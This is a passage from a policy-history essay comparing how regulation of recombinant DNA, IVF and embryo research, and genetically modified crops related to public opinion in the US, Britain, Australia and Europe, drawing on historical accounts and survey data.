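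OTA traces the loss of momentum to changes during 1977. The NIH had widened the membership and duties of its advisory committee, which made a new regulator seem less necessary. There was also new evidence on safety. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama wrote to the NIH that his experiments indicated work with K-12 posed no danger to people. His opinion carried weight because in 1974 he had argued for stricter limits than Berg's group proposed. In June 1977 a meeting of infectious-disease experts in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the alleged hazards were unsubstantiated. Other experiments suggested that genes already passed between lower and higher organisms in nature, and that the technique was therefore less novel than people had supposed.

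The first practical successes, including the cloning of a mammalian insulin gene, came at about the same time. Cook-Deegan thinks they drew attention away from possible risks and towards obvious benefits.

Scientists also lobbied hard, using the new findings and circulating some of the reports in draft. Harvard and two other universities formed Friends of DNA, which sent a newsletter to about 75 universities and hired a lobbyist. It is therefore hard to say how much of the change was due to the evidence and how much to the lobbying. King and others objected that the NIH had no programme for measuring the risks. The agency published a plan for one in April 1979, more than three months after it relaxed the rules.

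Safety evidence cannot be the whole explanation, though, because members who had heard the reassuring findings were still prepared to legislate. The Senate committee reported its bill in July 1977, a month after the Falmouth meeting, and the House committees reported theirs in March and April 1978.

Lawmakers could not agree on whether federal rules should preempt local ones. The House bill would have set national standards and required a city that wanted stricter ones to apply to the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare. Harvard was determined to have this clause, largely because of its quarrel with Cambridge. When an amendment weakened the wording, the university withdrew its support, and the chairman of the House Commerce Committee asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement. Congressional staff found errors in the lobbyist's draft, and the bill's sponsor wrote another version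 that restored the strong clause. In the Senate, Edward Kennedy, the sponsor of S. 1217, defended the right of local governments to be stricter. A White House aide told Chira that Cambridge had reached a workable compromise and that the administration would hate to override it.

The Cambridge ordinance is an awkward case of policy feedback, because it gave a rich university a reason to lobby Congress for a law that would overrule the city. The fight over the clause overriding local rules divided people who all wanted a federal statute. In June 1978 Kennedy and five other senators wrote to the Secretary, Joseph Califano, acknowledging that a law was unlikely and urging him to use the powers he already had. Califano asked the Food and Drug Administration to require companies seeking approval for a product to show that they had followed the guidelines. He also asked the Environmental Protection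 Agency to see what it could do.

Activity in Congress surged and then collapsed, which resembles Downs's issue-attention cycle, but that cycle is about public interest. In the accounts by OTA, Cook-Deegan and Chira, the decisive people were senators, university lobbyists and microbiologists, and none of the accounts describes a change of mind among voters.

Britain began in a similar way but ended with a statute. After Berg's group called for the pause, the Medical Research Council set up a working party under Lord Ashby to decide how British science should respond. One of its members, the biologist Sydney Brenner, also helped to organise Asilomar. By 1990, when Fredrickson was writing, an expert committee still advised on the work, but the bodies it advised had legal authority over recombinant DNA. Britain had therefore combined expert rules with statutory backing, which the American bills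 had tried and failed to do. This doesn't show that the British public had asked for more regulation.

### The breach at San Francisco

The guidelines had their first serious test early in 1977, while Congress was considering whether scientists could regulate themselves. Several laboratories were racing to clone the insulin gene. Researchers at UCSF wanted to use pBR322, a small ring of DNA that carries foreign genes into bacteria and was easier to use than the alternatives. The NIH committee approved it provisionally in mid-January, but the rules also required the director to certify it, and he had not done so.

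News of the approval reached UCSF by telephone. Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months, took it as permission and began work on the rat insulin gene, using the carrier pBR322. A colleague, Peter Seeburg, used the same carrier for the rat growth hormone gene. Ullrich learned at a laboratory meeting on 4 February that pBR322 was not certified. On 2 March he confirmed that he had cloned the gene, and on 19 March, after his department chairman had discussed the matter with the deputy director of the NIH, he destroyed the bacteria. He repeated the work with a carrier that the NIH certified in April. In May the laboratory announced the first cloning of a mammalian gene at a press conference, where nobody mentioned the earlier attempt.

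The public found out on 30 September, when Nicholas Wade reported the story in *Science*. A Senate hearing followed in November, and the university and the NIH decided to take no further action. In 1995 a federal judge, deciding a dispute over the resulting patent, cast doubt on what those investigations had found.

Cook-Deegan describes the breach as initially inadvertent, which seems fair, since two people made the same mistake. The breach is harder to characterize after 4 February, when Ullrich knew that the carrier was not certified. Nobody was in danger, and tests later showed that pBR322 was safer than the carrier that replaced it.

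The episode is mixed evidence of compliance. The researchers destroyed the clones and started again, which set them back in a very competitive race, so the rules had force. But disclosure was delayed, and Cook-Deegan believes that if the news had come out in the spring, when Congress was most inclined to act, it might have led to a stricter law with central review. He counts only one other known violation of the guidelines, by a doctor who deliberately put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad in 1980. This is a good record, but it covers only the violations that came to light, and it took a journalist to make the UCSF breach public.

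Harvard researchers complained that Cambridge's moratorium had kept them from a discovery that University of California scientists made in the spring of 1977. They may have meant the cloning of the insulin gene, which Harvard scientists were also attempting. If so, the laboratory that beat them had first succeeded by breaking the rules.

### What the public thought

No known poll from the 1970s asked about recombinant DNA. In *The polls–trends*, a review of surveys on genetics, Singer, Corning and Lamias write that the systematic study of opinion on the subject has a very short history. When OTA wrote about public attitudes in 1981, the one national survey it cited was about medical research. Of 1,679 adults, 70 percent thought that scarce new treatments would go to people who could pay or who knew an important doctor. That is evidence of distrust, but it has little to do with the safety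 of gene splicing. For evidence of concern about safety, OTA had to rely on events such as those in Cambridge.

By the definitions used here, the federal rules of 1975 and 1976 cannot have followed public opinion, because nobody had measured a demand for them, and they probably led it. Even in the 1980s, 39 percent of Americans had not heard of genetic engineering, according to a survey for the drug company Novo Laboratories that Agres reported in *U.S. Doesn't Know Beans About Genes*, so the share with a settled view on containment levels in 1976 must have been tiny.

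Good national figures became available in 1987, when OTA published a survey carried out with the polling firm Louis Harris & Associates. *The Future of Biotechnology* gives its main results on policy. Of the 1,273 adults surveyed, 77 percent agreed that genetically altered cells and microbes were potentially dangerous enough to require strict regulation. Asked about research into genetic engineering, 82 percent said it should continue and 13 percent said it should stop. A third thought it would be better if humans did not know how to alter cells at all, but most of that group still wanted the research to continue.

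The 77 percent figure deserves some caution. Respondents were agreeing or disagreeing with a statement that included a reason for its claim, and 55 percent of the same sample agreed that the risks had been greatly exaggerated. At least 32 percent must therefore have agreed with both statements. A person can sensibly hold both views, but some respondents may have been inclined to agree with any statement.

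Support was higher when people considered particular uses. *Environmental Applications of Biotechnology*, another chapter on the survey, gives these results:

| Use of genetic engineering | Approve | Strongly approve |
|---|---|---|
| New treatments for cancer | 96% | 75% |
| New vaccines | 91% | 57% |
| Cures for human genetic diseases | 87% | 54% |
| Disease-resistant crops | 87% | 53% |
| Frost-resistant crops | 85% | 48% |
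| More productive farm animals | 74% | 37% |
| Larger game fish | 66% | 25% |

OTA concluded that the public liked the technology much better in specific cases than in the abstract. Part of the difference may come from the wording, since interviewers told people to assume that none of the specific uses carried any direct risk to humans but gave no such assurance in the questions about regulation. The ranking of the uses is more reliable than the difference, because every use had the same introduction.

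Only 18 percent of respondents had heard of any danger from genetically engineered products, and 12 percent could name one. Yet 52 percent thought such products were at least somewhat likely to be a serious danger to people or the environment. Many probably based their answers on their general feelings about science, as Sturgis and Smith would expect.

The survey came after the NIH had been loosening its guidelines for more than eight years. Taken at face value, it means that the public wanted strict rules while officials were dismantling many of them, and that most people probably did not know this. Without an earlier poll for comparison, nobody can tell whether the guidelines had calmed the public, alarmed it or gone unnoticed.

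### Earned trust or a closed door

Cook-Deegan regards the guidelines as a remarkable success. Scientists stopped when they were unsure, wrote rules, mostly obeyed them and relaxed them as they learned more. He suggests faith in scientific self-regulation was arguably the main reason calls for a statute weakened. He contrasts the guidelines with the bans on federal money for fetal and embryo research, which left private work outside federal control.

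Fredrickson, who had strong reason to defend the process, is less sure. He writes that "half a decade of recriminations and anxiety" followed Asilomar. He also argues that a fair judgment of the conference must ignore the fact that the feared accidents never happened, since the participants could not have known that they wouldn't. This weakens much of the case for self-regulation, which usually rests on the scientists having turned out to be right. They still deserve credit for acting cautiously when they did not know.

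The dates only partly support the view that scientists chose the guests, the agenda and the regulators, and that other people had no say until the Cambridge council intervened. George Wald, a Nobel-winning Harvard biologist, expressed this view when he told Chira that "everything possible is done" to convince the public that the subject is beyond its comprehension. But a Senate subcommittee held a hearing two months after Asilomar. The NIH committee began looking for nonscientists in the summer of 1975 and added one in January 1976. Fredrickson held public hearings on the draft guidelines that February, months before the Cambridge moratorium.

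These openings were small, however. A second nonscientist joined the committee in August 1976, and the number stayed at two for more than two years. Legislators may have had the faith that Cook-Deegan describes, but there is no evidence that the wider public shared it or was asked about it.

Wald's complaint seems to me too harsh about the scientists' motives and about right on their habits.

The membership of the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee changed substantially only in December 1978, when HEW Secretary Joseph Califano appointed fourteen new members, six of them from outside biology. The NIH also required local committees to draw a fifth of their members from the general public. The same revision began to loosen the rules.

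## The record on IVF and embryo research, 1969 to today

IVF reached the public far more suddenly than recombinant DNA. The birth of Louise Brown in July 1978 made almost everyone in both Britain and the United States aware of it within days. Twelve years later, Britain had a statute on fertility treatment and embryo research and a regulator to enforce it. The US government had no such law and funded none of the research, so it had little say over treatment or research.

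In 1969, about a decade before the first IVF baby was born, the Cambridge physiologist Robert Edwards reported that he had fertilised human eggs in the laboratory. In 1971 he and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe asked the Medical Research Council (MRC), which funds British medical research with public money, for long-term support. The MRC refused. According to *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011), the MRC thought it would be unethical to transfer embryos created this way to women without satisfactory evidence that the children would face no extra risk of abnormality.

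The sociologist Bernard Barber recalled that concern about IVF in the early 1970s stayed within "small and knowledgeable elites". His statement was printed in the appendix to *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), a report by the Ethics Advisory Board, which advised the US health department. Even the *Hastings Center Report*, a leading journal of medical ethics, published no article on human IVF in its first eight years.

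### American opinion in the first weeks

Gallup interviewed Americans from 4 to 7 August 1978, less than two weeks after the birth of the first IVF baby. Ninety-three percent had heard of the baby, and 42 percent of those could correctly explain how doctors had done it. This awareness was unusually high for a new technique. Fewer Americans had heard of genetic engineering even in the 1980s.

Gallup then described the operation to everyone, gave the argument against it that it was "not natural" and the argument for it that it let a couple have a child, and asked which view was closer to their own. Sixty percent were in favour and 13 percent had no opinion. Gallup's report at the time said 27 percent were opposed, while *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* (Kiefer 2003) gives 28 percent and a sample of 2,684. Just over half said they would use IVF themselves if they could not otherwise have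 a child.

People who could explain the procedure favoured it by 75 percent to 17, and those who could not favoured it by 53 to 34. Gallup concluded that understanding was the key to support. But education could explain both, since college-educated respondents were much more likely to understand the procedure and to favour it.

Louis Harris and Associates telephoned 1,501 women in the same week for *Parents* magazine and asked about more details. Only 52 percent approved of the procedure and 24 percent were unsure, but 85 percent said it should be available to married couples who could not otherwise have children. Like the Americans OTA surveyed about genetic engineering nine years later, the women approved of a specific use more than the technique in general.

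Most of these women approved of IVF, but 63 percent would have prohibited it until further tests showed its effect on birth defects, and only 24 percent wanted it available immediately. The survey therefore found demand for a temporary ban almost at once.

Harris's respondents were less comfortable with discarding unused embryos. Asked whether doctors should be allowed to fertilise several eggs and discard all but one, 45 percent said yes and 40 percent no. They opposed federal money for research on test-tube babies by 50 percent to 42. Gallup's report had opened by claiming that most Americans would approve of federal funding, although none of the questions it printed mentioned funding. Gallup had inferred support for the research from support for the treatment, and Harris's result suggests that this was wrong.

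### Twenty years of Australian polls

The best evidence of how opinion changed afterwards comes from Australia. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* (Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues, 2003) analysed fourteen national surveys of about 1,000 people each, conducted between 1981 and 2001. Every survey asked whether people approved of IVF for infertile married couples, without giving any background information. Approval rose from 77 percent in 1981 to 86 percent in 2001.

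Public support for IVF in Australia fell by eight points in the year after the first survey, then recovered over the following decade. Kovacs and colleagues think the drop may have been due to bad publicity about issues such as discarded embryos. One of the researchers, Carl Wood, had an interest in the result because he had helped to produce some of Australia's first IVF pregnancies, but the trend is fairly trustworthy because the survey wording stayed the same.

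The surveys also asked about less familiar uses:

| Use | Year | Approve | Disapprove | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couples donating spare embryos to other couples | 1982 | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| | 1993 | 65% | 30% | 5% |
| Another woman carrying a couple's embryo | 1982 | 32% | 44% | 24% |
| The same, for payment | 1993 | 30% | 59% | 11% |
| The same, without payment | 1993 | 53% | 36% | 11% |

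On embryo donation, approval rose by as much as the undecided share fell, while disapproval did not change. Opinion on surrogacy, in which another woman carries the baby, also became firmer, but in opposite directions depending on whether she was paid. The comparison is rough because the 1982 question did not mention payment. Still, it suggests that people who were initially uncertain about IVF came to like some uses and dislike others, rather than forming a single opinion of the technology.

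The Australian government had no specific funding for IVF until 1990. Support for covering IVF through public health insurance rose from 70 percent in 1981 to 79 percent in 2000. Approval of IVF itself also rose nine points over almost the same period, so the funding may have had no separate effect on public opinion.

### Britain appoints a committee

In 1982 the British government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead an inquiry into IVF and related techniques. Kenneth Clarke, the health secretary who later took the resulting bill through the Commons, told Parliament there had been "no wide public controversy" when the government approached her (Hansard, 1990). By his account, ministers foresaw a problem and sought advice before most people knew about it.

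Clarke was defending his own government's foresight, and others remember more alarm. Peter Braude, an obstetrician who was doing embryo research at the time, said in a 2023 talk that the government appointed the committee to "quell the hysteria" and the fear that science was getting ahead of itself, according to a report by the Progress Educational Trust, a British fertility and genetics charity. He did not estimate how many people shared that fear. Both accounts may be right if the alarm was confined to newspapers, churches and the medical profession.

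The committee had sixteen members, including Warnock. It considered evidence from about 300 individuals and organisations with relevant expertise and received 695 letters and submissions from the public, according to *A 14-day limit for bioethics* (Cavaliere, 2017). Some people believed that an embryo was a person from fertilisation, which would rule out research at any stage, while others thought it was only a cluster of cells. Warnock did not expect to settle this dispute, so she looked for a rule that both sides could accept.

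The committee considered stopping research at the fifth day after fertilisation, when an embryo begins to implant in the womb, or the eleventh, when it finishes. Anne McLaren, a developmental biologist on the committee, proposed the fourteenth day, when a line of cells called the primitive streak appears. On 9 November 1983, the members adopted the streak as the basis for their rule (Franklin, 2019, *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*).

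The committee chose 14 days for two main reasons. Until about then, an embryo can still split into twins or merge with another, so it is not yet one definite individual. It also cannot feel pain, because the nervous system begins to develop at about 17 days. The committee subtracted a few days from that to be safe. Chan (2018), in *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*, stresses that the committee never claimed an embryo suddenly acquires moral status on day 14. She traces the rule to Warnock's report and the Ethics Advisory Board's 1979 report.

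Critics on both sides called the limit arbitrary, arguing that nothing morally decisive separates a 13-day embryo from a 15-day one. They also complained that the committee had avoided the question of whether an embryo is a person. Three committee members refused to endorse the recommendation on research. Cavaliere replies that the critics misunderstood the committee's job, which was to maintain public trust and produce workable rules.

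The limit was also easy for scientists to accept because it permitted everything they could do at the time. Nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for much more than a week.

### Parliament turns against the research

The Warnock report, published in July 1984, made 63 recommendations, including a statutory body to license both treatment and research. In the first parliamentary debates that autumn, most speakers in both Houses opposed embryo research. According to an internal MRC memo, several scientists wanted urgent public relations work "while public opinion is still being formed".

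According to the same memo, Norman Fowler, the minister responsible for health, was worried about pressure for a moratorium and interested in voluntary self-regulation. In 1985 the MRC and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority, which inspected centres and issued licences that were not legally required. As at Asilomar, scientists accepted voluntary rules partly because they feared stricter legal controls.

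Enoch Powell, an Ulster Unionist MP, had already introduced a bill to ban the creation or use of human embryos for any purpose except helping an infertile woman become pregnant. On 15 February 1985 the Commons approved it in principle, at its second reading, by 238 votes to 66. It never became law because opponents made long speeches at a later stage until it ran out of time.

MPs had conflicting signals about what the public thought. By April 1985 the government had received over 4,000 letters about the Warnock report, nearly all expressing concern about embryo research (Hansard, 1985). Of the organisations that commented on research, 99 broadly supported the recommendations and 72 opposed them. By December the figures were 105 and 75 (written answer, Hansard, 1985). People who write to ministers are an issue public in Converse's sense, and professional bodies are another, so neither count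 is much evidence of what everyone else thought.

A Marplan poll that April is better evidence of public opinion. Thirty-two percent supported embryo research, but support rose to 51 percent when nearly half of the opponents changed their minds after being asked to suppose that it would help eliminate genetic diseases. The figures imply that roughly 40 percent had been opposed at first and the rest undecided. MPs had voted for Powell's ban by more than three to one, so they were much more hostile to the research than the public was. But scientists could claim majority support only on the condition that the research would prevent disease.

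### Whether British attitudes hardened

The historian Duncan Wilson, whom Cavaliere follows, argues that British attitudes to IVF became more critical after the first excitement over Louise Brown, and that this contributed to calls for oversight. Testing this properly would require asking British people the same question in 1978 and again a few years later. Marplan's poll can't be used as the later survey because it was about research, not treatment.

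The Australian series shows that support may fall after a country's first IVF births, but that the fall can be small and temporary. Approval there was still close to 70 percent at its lowest reported point. If British opinion of IVF behaved similarly, it cooled somewhat but remained favourable.

There is much better evidence that the subject of debate changed. In 1978 people were reacting to a healthy baby and her parents, but by 1984 politicians were arguing about embryos that scientists would study and then destroy. Harris had found both reactions in the same American women within two weeks of the birth. The change Wilson describes may therefore have come less from people revising their view of IVF than from the debate moving to the part of it they had always liked least. The letters and speeches support his claim about politics and the press, but they do not show that the general public's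 views changed.

### From Powell's bill to the 1990 Act

Scientists who favoured embryo research formed a campaign group called Progress in November 1985. Its strongest argument became preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD), in which doctors test IVF embryos for an inherited disease and transfer only the unaffected ones.

Powell approved of PGD, provided that nobody created embryos solely for research. This appalled some of his allies, and the chairman of an association of lawyers opposed to abortion withdrew his support from the bill because it would allow doctors to discard embryos with genetic defects. Campaigners for embryo research used Powell's position to argue that doctors could not offer PGD until somebody had done the research he wanted to forbid. Powell and his supporters demanded to see actual research projects.

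Theodosiou and Johnson think this challenge helped to produce them. Other scientists had shown in 1968 that the idea could work in rabbits, but there was little interest in using it on humans until 1986, when two scientific meetings discussed how to do so. They conclude that the political debate and the technology drove each other, which is close to Jasanoff's idea of co-production. Johnson was himself one of the original campaigners, and politics was probably only part of the cause, because a method for copying tiny amounts of DNA became available at the same time. The campaign certainly changed its emphasis. A briefing that Progress sent to every MP in January 1988 had five lines on IVF treatment and 28 on preventing handicap.

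Meanwhile, the government was moving slowly towards a statute. It had acted quickly only on commercial surrogacy agencies, which Parliament unanimously restricted in 1985. On the other issues, the government held a consultation in 1986, in which 70 percent of responses supported a statutory licensing authority, and published its plans in 1987.

The bill the government introduced in the House of Lords in November 1989 contained two versions of the crucial clause. One let the new authority license embryo research, and the other did not. The Lords chose to allow research. Ministers then proposed amendments in the Commons that would reverse this, so that MPs would face the same choice. The parties gave MPs a free vote, with no instructions on how to vote.

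Clarke supported embryo research himself but said the government had no collective view. According to Hansard, he told MPs that anyone could legally do any research on embryos, even try to create a hybrid of human and animal, and that only voluntary guidelines and scientists' sense of responsibility prevented this. The alternative clauses separated the question of whether to regulate, on which most members agreed, from whether to allow research, which divided them. Supporters of regulation could therefore disagree about embryo research without losing the whole bill, whereas American supporters of a recombinant DNA statute had lost theirs over local rules.

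Robert Winston's team at Hammersmith Hospital announced the first pregnancies after preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD) five days before the Commons voted, on 23 April 1990, to allow embryo research. Winston believed that the result had decisively changed opinion in Parliament, and *Species Choice and Model Use* also credits PGD with winning public support and dividing the opposition.

The result is not a clean test of that belief, because a general election in 1987 had changed the membership of the Commons and MPs faced a different choice. In 1985 MPs who disliked unregulated research could vote only for Powell's ban, but in 1990 they could vote for research under licence, with criminal penalties. *The embryo as moral work object*, a study of staff in PGD clinics, describes the creation of a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), as crucial to the Act's passage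 because it made research publicly accountable.

The evidence on whether the Act followed or led opinion is mixed. The inquiry that shaped it began before there was any measured public demand in Britain. By the time Parliament voted in 1990, the public had heard six years of argument, and as early as 1985 half had been willing to accept research for a medical purpose. The 1990 decision was closer to that position than Parliament's 1985 vote had been, though MPs may simply have found the same argument convincing.

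In February 2003 the polling firm MORI interviewed 2,001 people and found that seven in ten supported using embryos for medical research (Ipsos, *Seven In Ten Members Of The Public Support The Use Of Embryos*). The best comparison is Marplan's 51 percent, since both questions mentioned a medical purpose. The law may have reassured people in the years between, but so may the births of thousands of healthy IVF babies, and we can't separate these explanations using two differently worded polls.

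### How the United States lost control of the field

American rules barred federal funding of research on human IVF unless an Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed it. The board existed from 1977 to 1980. In a 1979 report, it found some of this research acceptable and recommended changing the rules to allow it, but the health secretary never accepted the recommendation.

The government then moved the board's budget to a new presidential commission on medical ethics, which covered a broader range of issues but did not review individual projects. The board closed in 1980, but the rule requiring its approval stayed in force, so federal funding became impossible although Congress had not voted to forbid it. Cook-Deegan reports that Otis Bowen, a later health secretary, intended to set up a new board but left office just before he could sign its charter.

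This outcome matched the view of most women in the Harris survey, who opposed federal money, but probably by coincidence, because the ban began with a budget transfer. Its survival for more than a decade is harder to explain as an accident, since officials could have ended it at any time and research on fetuses and embryos was tied to the politics of abortion.

IVF went ahead without federal money because private centres paid for the work out of patients' fees and donations. They had plenty of potential patients. In the Harris survey, 28 percent of women had either tried for a year to become pregnant without success or heard from a doctor that they would have trouble having a baby. Clinics that took no federal money for human research did not have to follow the federal rules on it.

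The NIH had controlled recombinant DNA research through its grants, but it had no IVF grants to withdraw. OTA wrote in 1988 that the funding moratorium had eliminated "the most direct line of authority" by which the government could influence the field and prevent unacceptable practices. People who opposed the research on moral grounds had kept their taxes from funding it, but in doing so had left the federal government with no say in how private laboratories treated embryos.

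Britain's licences, by contrast, apply to a clinic regardless of who pays for its work. But Braude points out that the 1990 Act said little about patient care and assumed that the National Health Service would pay for most IVF, which has not happened.

Congress and President Clinton removed legal obstacles to federal funding of embryo research in 1993. That October, newspapers reported that researchers at George Washington University had "cloned" a human embryo, and the NIH, which was already cautious, asked a panel for advice the following year. In 1996 Congress added the Dickey-Wicker amendment to its annual spending law, barring federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos, and it has renewed the amendment repeatedly. The amendment replaced a gap in the rules with a deliberate policy, but it still applies only to federal money.

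### Alabama and the status of embryos

Americans have meanwhile become comfortable with IVF. In a 2024 Gallup survey, 82 percent called it morally acceptable, according to Baptist News Global. That February, the Alabama Supreme Court ruled that frozen embryos were human beings, which put clinics and patients at legal risk. Within weeks, the state legislature passed a law to protect them from liability.

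This sequence fits responsive government better than any other episode in the history of IVF. The public already had a settled, favourable view of IVF when the ruling suddenly drew attention to it. Elected politicians acted at once to protect the treatment, although many of them opposed abortion, and they did so without deciding what an embryo is.

In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 62 percent favoured protecting access to IVF. People were still divided on whether life begins at conception, so that a fertilised egg has the same rights as a pregnant woman, with 28 percent agreeing and 52 percent disagreeing. Flanders reports these figures in *A new poll says 6 in 10 adults support IVF*, an article for the anti-abortion group Live Action, and argues that respondents had not heard what happens to embryos in IVF. Harris's 1978 results partly support her argument,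 because approval then was much lower for discarding embryos than for helping couples. But after nearly half a century of IVF, it is hard to call public support for it uninformed.

### Moving the 14-day limit

Two research groups showed in 2016 that they could keep human embryos alive for 12 or 13 days, almost twice as long as before. Both stopped because of the 14-day rule, even though one was based in the United States, where the limit comes from guidelines rather than law.

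The 14-day limit now restricts research on gastrulation, the stage at which an embryo's cells form the layers that become different tissues. This stage begins when the primitive streak appears. Some scientists and ethicists want to extend the limit because studying gastrulation might help to explain miscarriages and birth defects. Cavaliere objects that the rule was a compromise between people with incompatible moral views and was never based on usefulness or feasibility. She argues that abandoning it once it becomes inconvenient would damage public trust. Chan thinks the limit should be open to change after early and wide public discussion. She considers an extension to a limit such as 28 days modest, since nobody would be close to growing a baby in a laboratory.

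She also describes a problem that extending the 14-day limit would not fix. Scientists can now grow structures from stem cells that resemble early embryos but do not come from a fertilised egg. It is unclear whether a law on embryos covers them, and they have no day of fertilisation from which to count the 14 days. This is a clear case of the pacing problem, because the 14-day rule fits the technology of 1984 better than today's.

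In 2024 the HFEA backed extending the limit on embryo research to 28 days, which only Parliament can do because the limit is in statute. The public's views are getting attention earlier than they did in 1982. The Center for Genetics and Society's *United Kingdom* page lists among its recent news an international survey of attitudes to using embryos in treatment and research, published in July 2026 by the Progress Educational Trust and the European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology.

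## The record on genetically modified crops and food, 1986 to today

The United States decided how to regulate genetically modified (GM) crops in 1986, and the European Community passed its own law in 1990. Both acted before GM food was on sale and before most people had a view of it, yet GM farming became widespread only in the United States. *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018) reports that American farmers were growing about 72 million hectares of GM crops by 2016. The European Union allowed farmers to grow just one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, which covered roughly 100,000 hectares in Spain.

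### Two early frameworks

The American policy, the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, divided the work among agencies that already had legal powers, without a new statute. The Department of Agriculture would check whether a plant could become a pest, the Environmental Protection Agency would regulate pesticides, including any that a plant makes itself, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would regulate food. Regulators were supposed to judge a product by its characteristics and ignore the method that produced it. In 1992 the FDA applied this principle to GM food and required neither special safety tests nor labels.

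No one had measured public demand for this arrangement. A year later, OTA's survey found that most Americans favoured strict regulation, which the arrangement did not clearly provide.

The European law had a more contentious start. *Controlling Controversial Science* (McManigal 2013), an Oxford thesis based partly on interviews with officials, traces it through the European Commission, which drafts the Community's laws. The Commission's research department wanted only to coordinate national rules, partly because an American report in 1984 had shown Europe falling behind in biotechnology. But a European Parliament inquiry that began in 1985 called for a moratorium on releasing GM organisms until there was a law, and in 1986 Denmark banned releases unless a minister approved them case by case. In November 1986 the Commission decided to legislate, saying it wanted to give businesses certainty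 and address public concern.

The environment department took charge of the drafting. It had recently produced a law on hazardous chemicals after the 1976 accident at Seveso in Italy, and some colleagues complained that it was treating GM organisms like toxic waste. It chose to regulate the process of genetic engineering, so a weedkiller-resistant plant would need approval if scientists inserted the gene but not if breeders obtained the same resistance by crossing. Sixteen European Nobel laureates wrote to defend the technique as safe and to question the need for a law. Biotechnology companies formed a joint lobby only in mid-1989, too late to change much.

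The Council, where member states' governments vote, unanimously adopted the directive on deliberate release on 23 April 1990. McManigal found that the public knew little about the subject at the time and that environmental groups had not yet begun a major campaign, so the law came before public opinion. The Commission had mentioned public concern four years earlier, and one could argue that it was anticipating voters, but the concern it could point to came mostly from politicians in Strasbourg, Denmark and Germany.

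### The first imports

A company that wanted to sell a GM crop in Europe applied to one member state. If that state approved and no other country objected, the company could sell the crop throughout the Community. If another country objected, the application went to a committee of national officials, which needed a qualified majority (a weighted vote well above half) to approve it. If the committee failed to agree, the application went to the Council. If the Council could neither approve it by a qualified majority nor reject it unanimously, the application returned to the Commission, which had to approve it.

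So the rules favoured approval. They also gave every government several chances to object, and in practice at least one objected to every application. The directive covered harm to the environment but set no test for whether a GM food was safe to eat, and countries could require labels only where they had shown a risk. A European law on the safety of new foods did not take effect until May 1997.

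In early 1996 Zeneca began selling a GM tomato paste in British supermarkets, with a label on the tin and leaflets in the shops. It sold very well. In March, scientists said that bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"), a fatal brain disease of cattle, had spread to people. Officials had assured the public for years that British beef was safe. A worldwide ban on British beef followed. The episode gave people a good reason to doubt officials who vouched for food, although BSE has nothing to do with genetic engineering.

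American soya arrived that autumn without labels. Only about 2 percent of the American crop was genetically modified, but exporters mixed it with the rest and refused to separate it. Around 60 percent of processed food in British supermarkets contained soya, so it was much harder for shoppers to avoid than Zeneca's tin.

The Swiss company Ciba Geigy then sought approval for a maize that carried a gene for resistance to the antibiotic ampicillin. Critics feared that the resistance could pass to farm animals. The committee could not agree and the Council did not act, so in early 1997 the Commission approved the maize, as the law required. The European Parliament condemned the decision by 407 votes to 2. Austria and Luxembourg banned the crop under a safeguard clause meant for exceptional cases, and when the Commission tried to overturn the bans, the other governments upheld them.

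### What the Eurobarometer recorded

The Eurobarometer, the Commission's regular opinion survey, covered biotechnology in 1991, 1993, 1996, 1999, 2002, 2005 and 2010, interviewing about 1,000 people in each country. The first survey came a year after the directive, so there is no comparable data from before the law.

Every survey through 2010 asked whether a list of technologies would improve people's way of life over the next 20 years, have no effect or make things worse. Interviewers accepted "don't know" but did not offer it. Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues (2006), in *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005*, summarise the answers in an index:

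index = 100 × (optimists − pessimists) ÷ (optimists + pessimists + those expecting no effect)

In 2005, 52 percent of respondents were optimistic about biotechnology, 12 percent were pessimistic and 13 percent expected no effect. The index subtracts pessimists from optimists and divides by the total of all three groups, which gives 100 × 40 ÷ 77, or about 52. It leaves out the 22 percent who did not know. Half the sample was asked about "biotechnology" and half about "genetic engineering", and optimism was 8 points higher for "biotechnology".

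Across the Community, the share of optimists fell from 50 percent in 1991 to 41 percent in 1999, while the share of pessimists rose from 11 to 23 percent. In Britain the index fell from 53 in 1991 to 47 in 1993, 26 in 1996 and 5 in 1999. Bauer and Gaskell, in *Researching the public sphere of biotechnology*, call 1996 and 1997 the watershed, when GM soya and then Dolly, the cloned sheep, changed the image of the technology. They add that concern had been building slowly for two decades, and the British figures support this. The 1996 interviews took place in October and November, just as the soya was arriving, and more than half of the British decline had already happened by then. In Germany the index dropped from 42 to 17 between 1991 and 1993, well before the soya arrived, and then recovered slightly.

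A separate set of questions, repeated from 1996, asked people whether GM food was useful, risky, morally acceptable and something to encourage. Sixteen combinations of answers are possible, but only three were common. Outright supporters thought GM food was useful, acceptable and safe. Risk-tolerant supporters thought it was risky but worth having, and opponents thought it was risky, useless and wrong. Gaskell and colleagues call these three groups the "decided public". The table gives the percentage of the decided public who were supporters of either kind.

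| Country | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 80 | 70 | 74 | 74 |
| Netherlands | 78 | 75 | 65 | 48 |
| Belgium | 72 | 47 | 56 | 45 |
| United Kingdom | 67 | 47 | 63 | 48 |
| Germany | 56 | 49 | 48 | 30 |
| France | 54 | 35 | 30 | 29 |
| Greece | 49 | 19 | 24 | 12 |
| Austria | 31 | 30 | 47 | 25 |

In 1996 supporters were in the majority in eleven of the fifteen member states, and in 1999 in only five.

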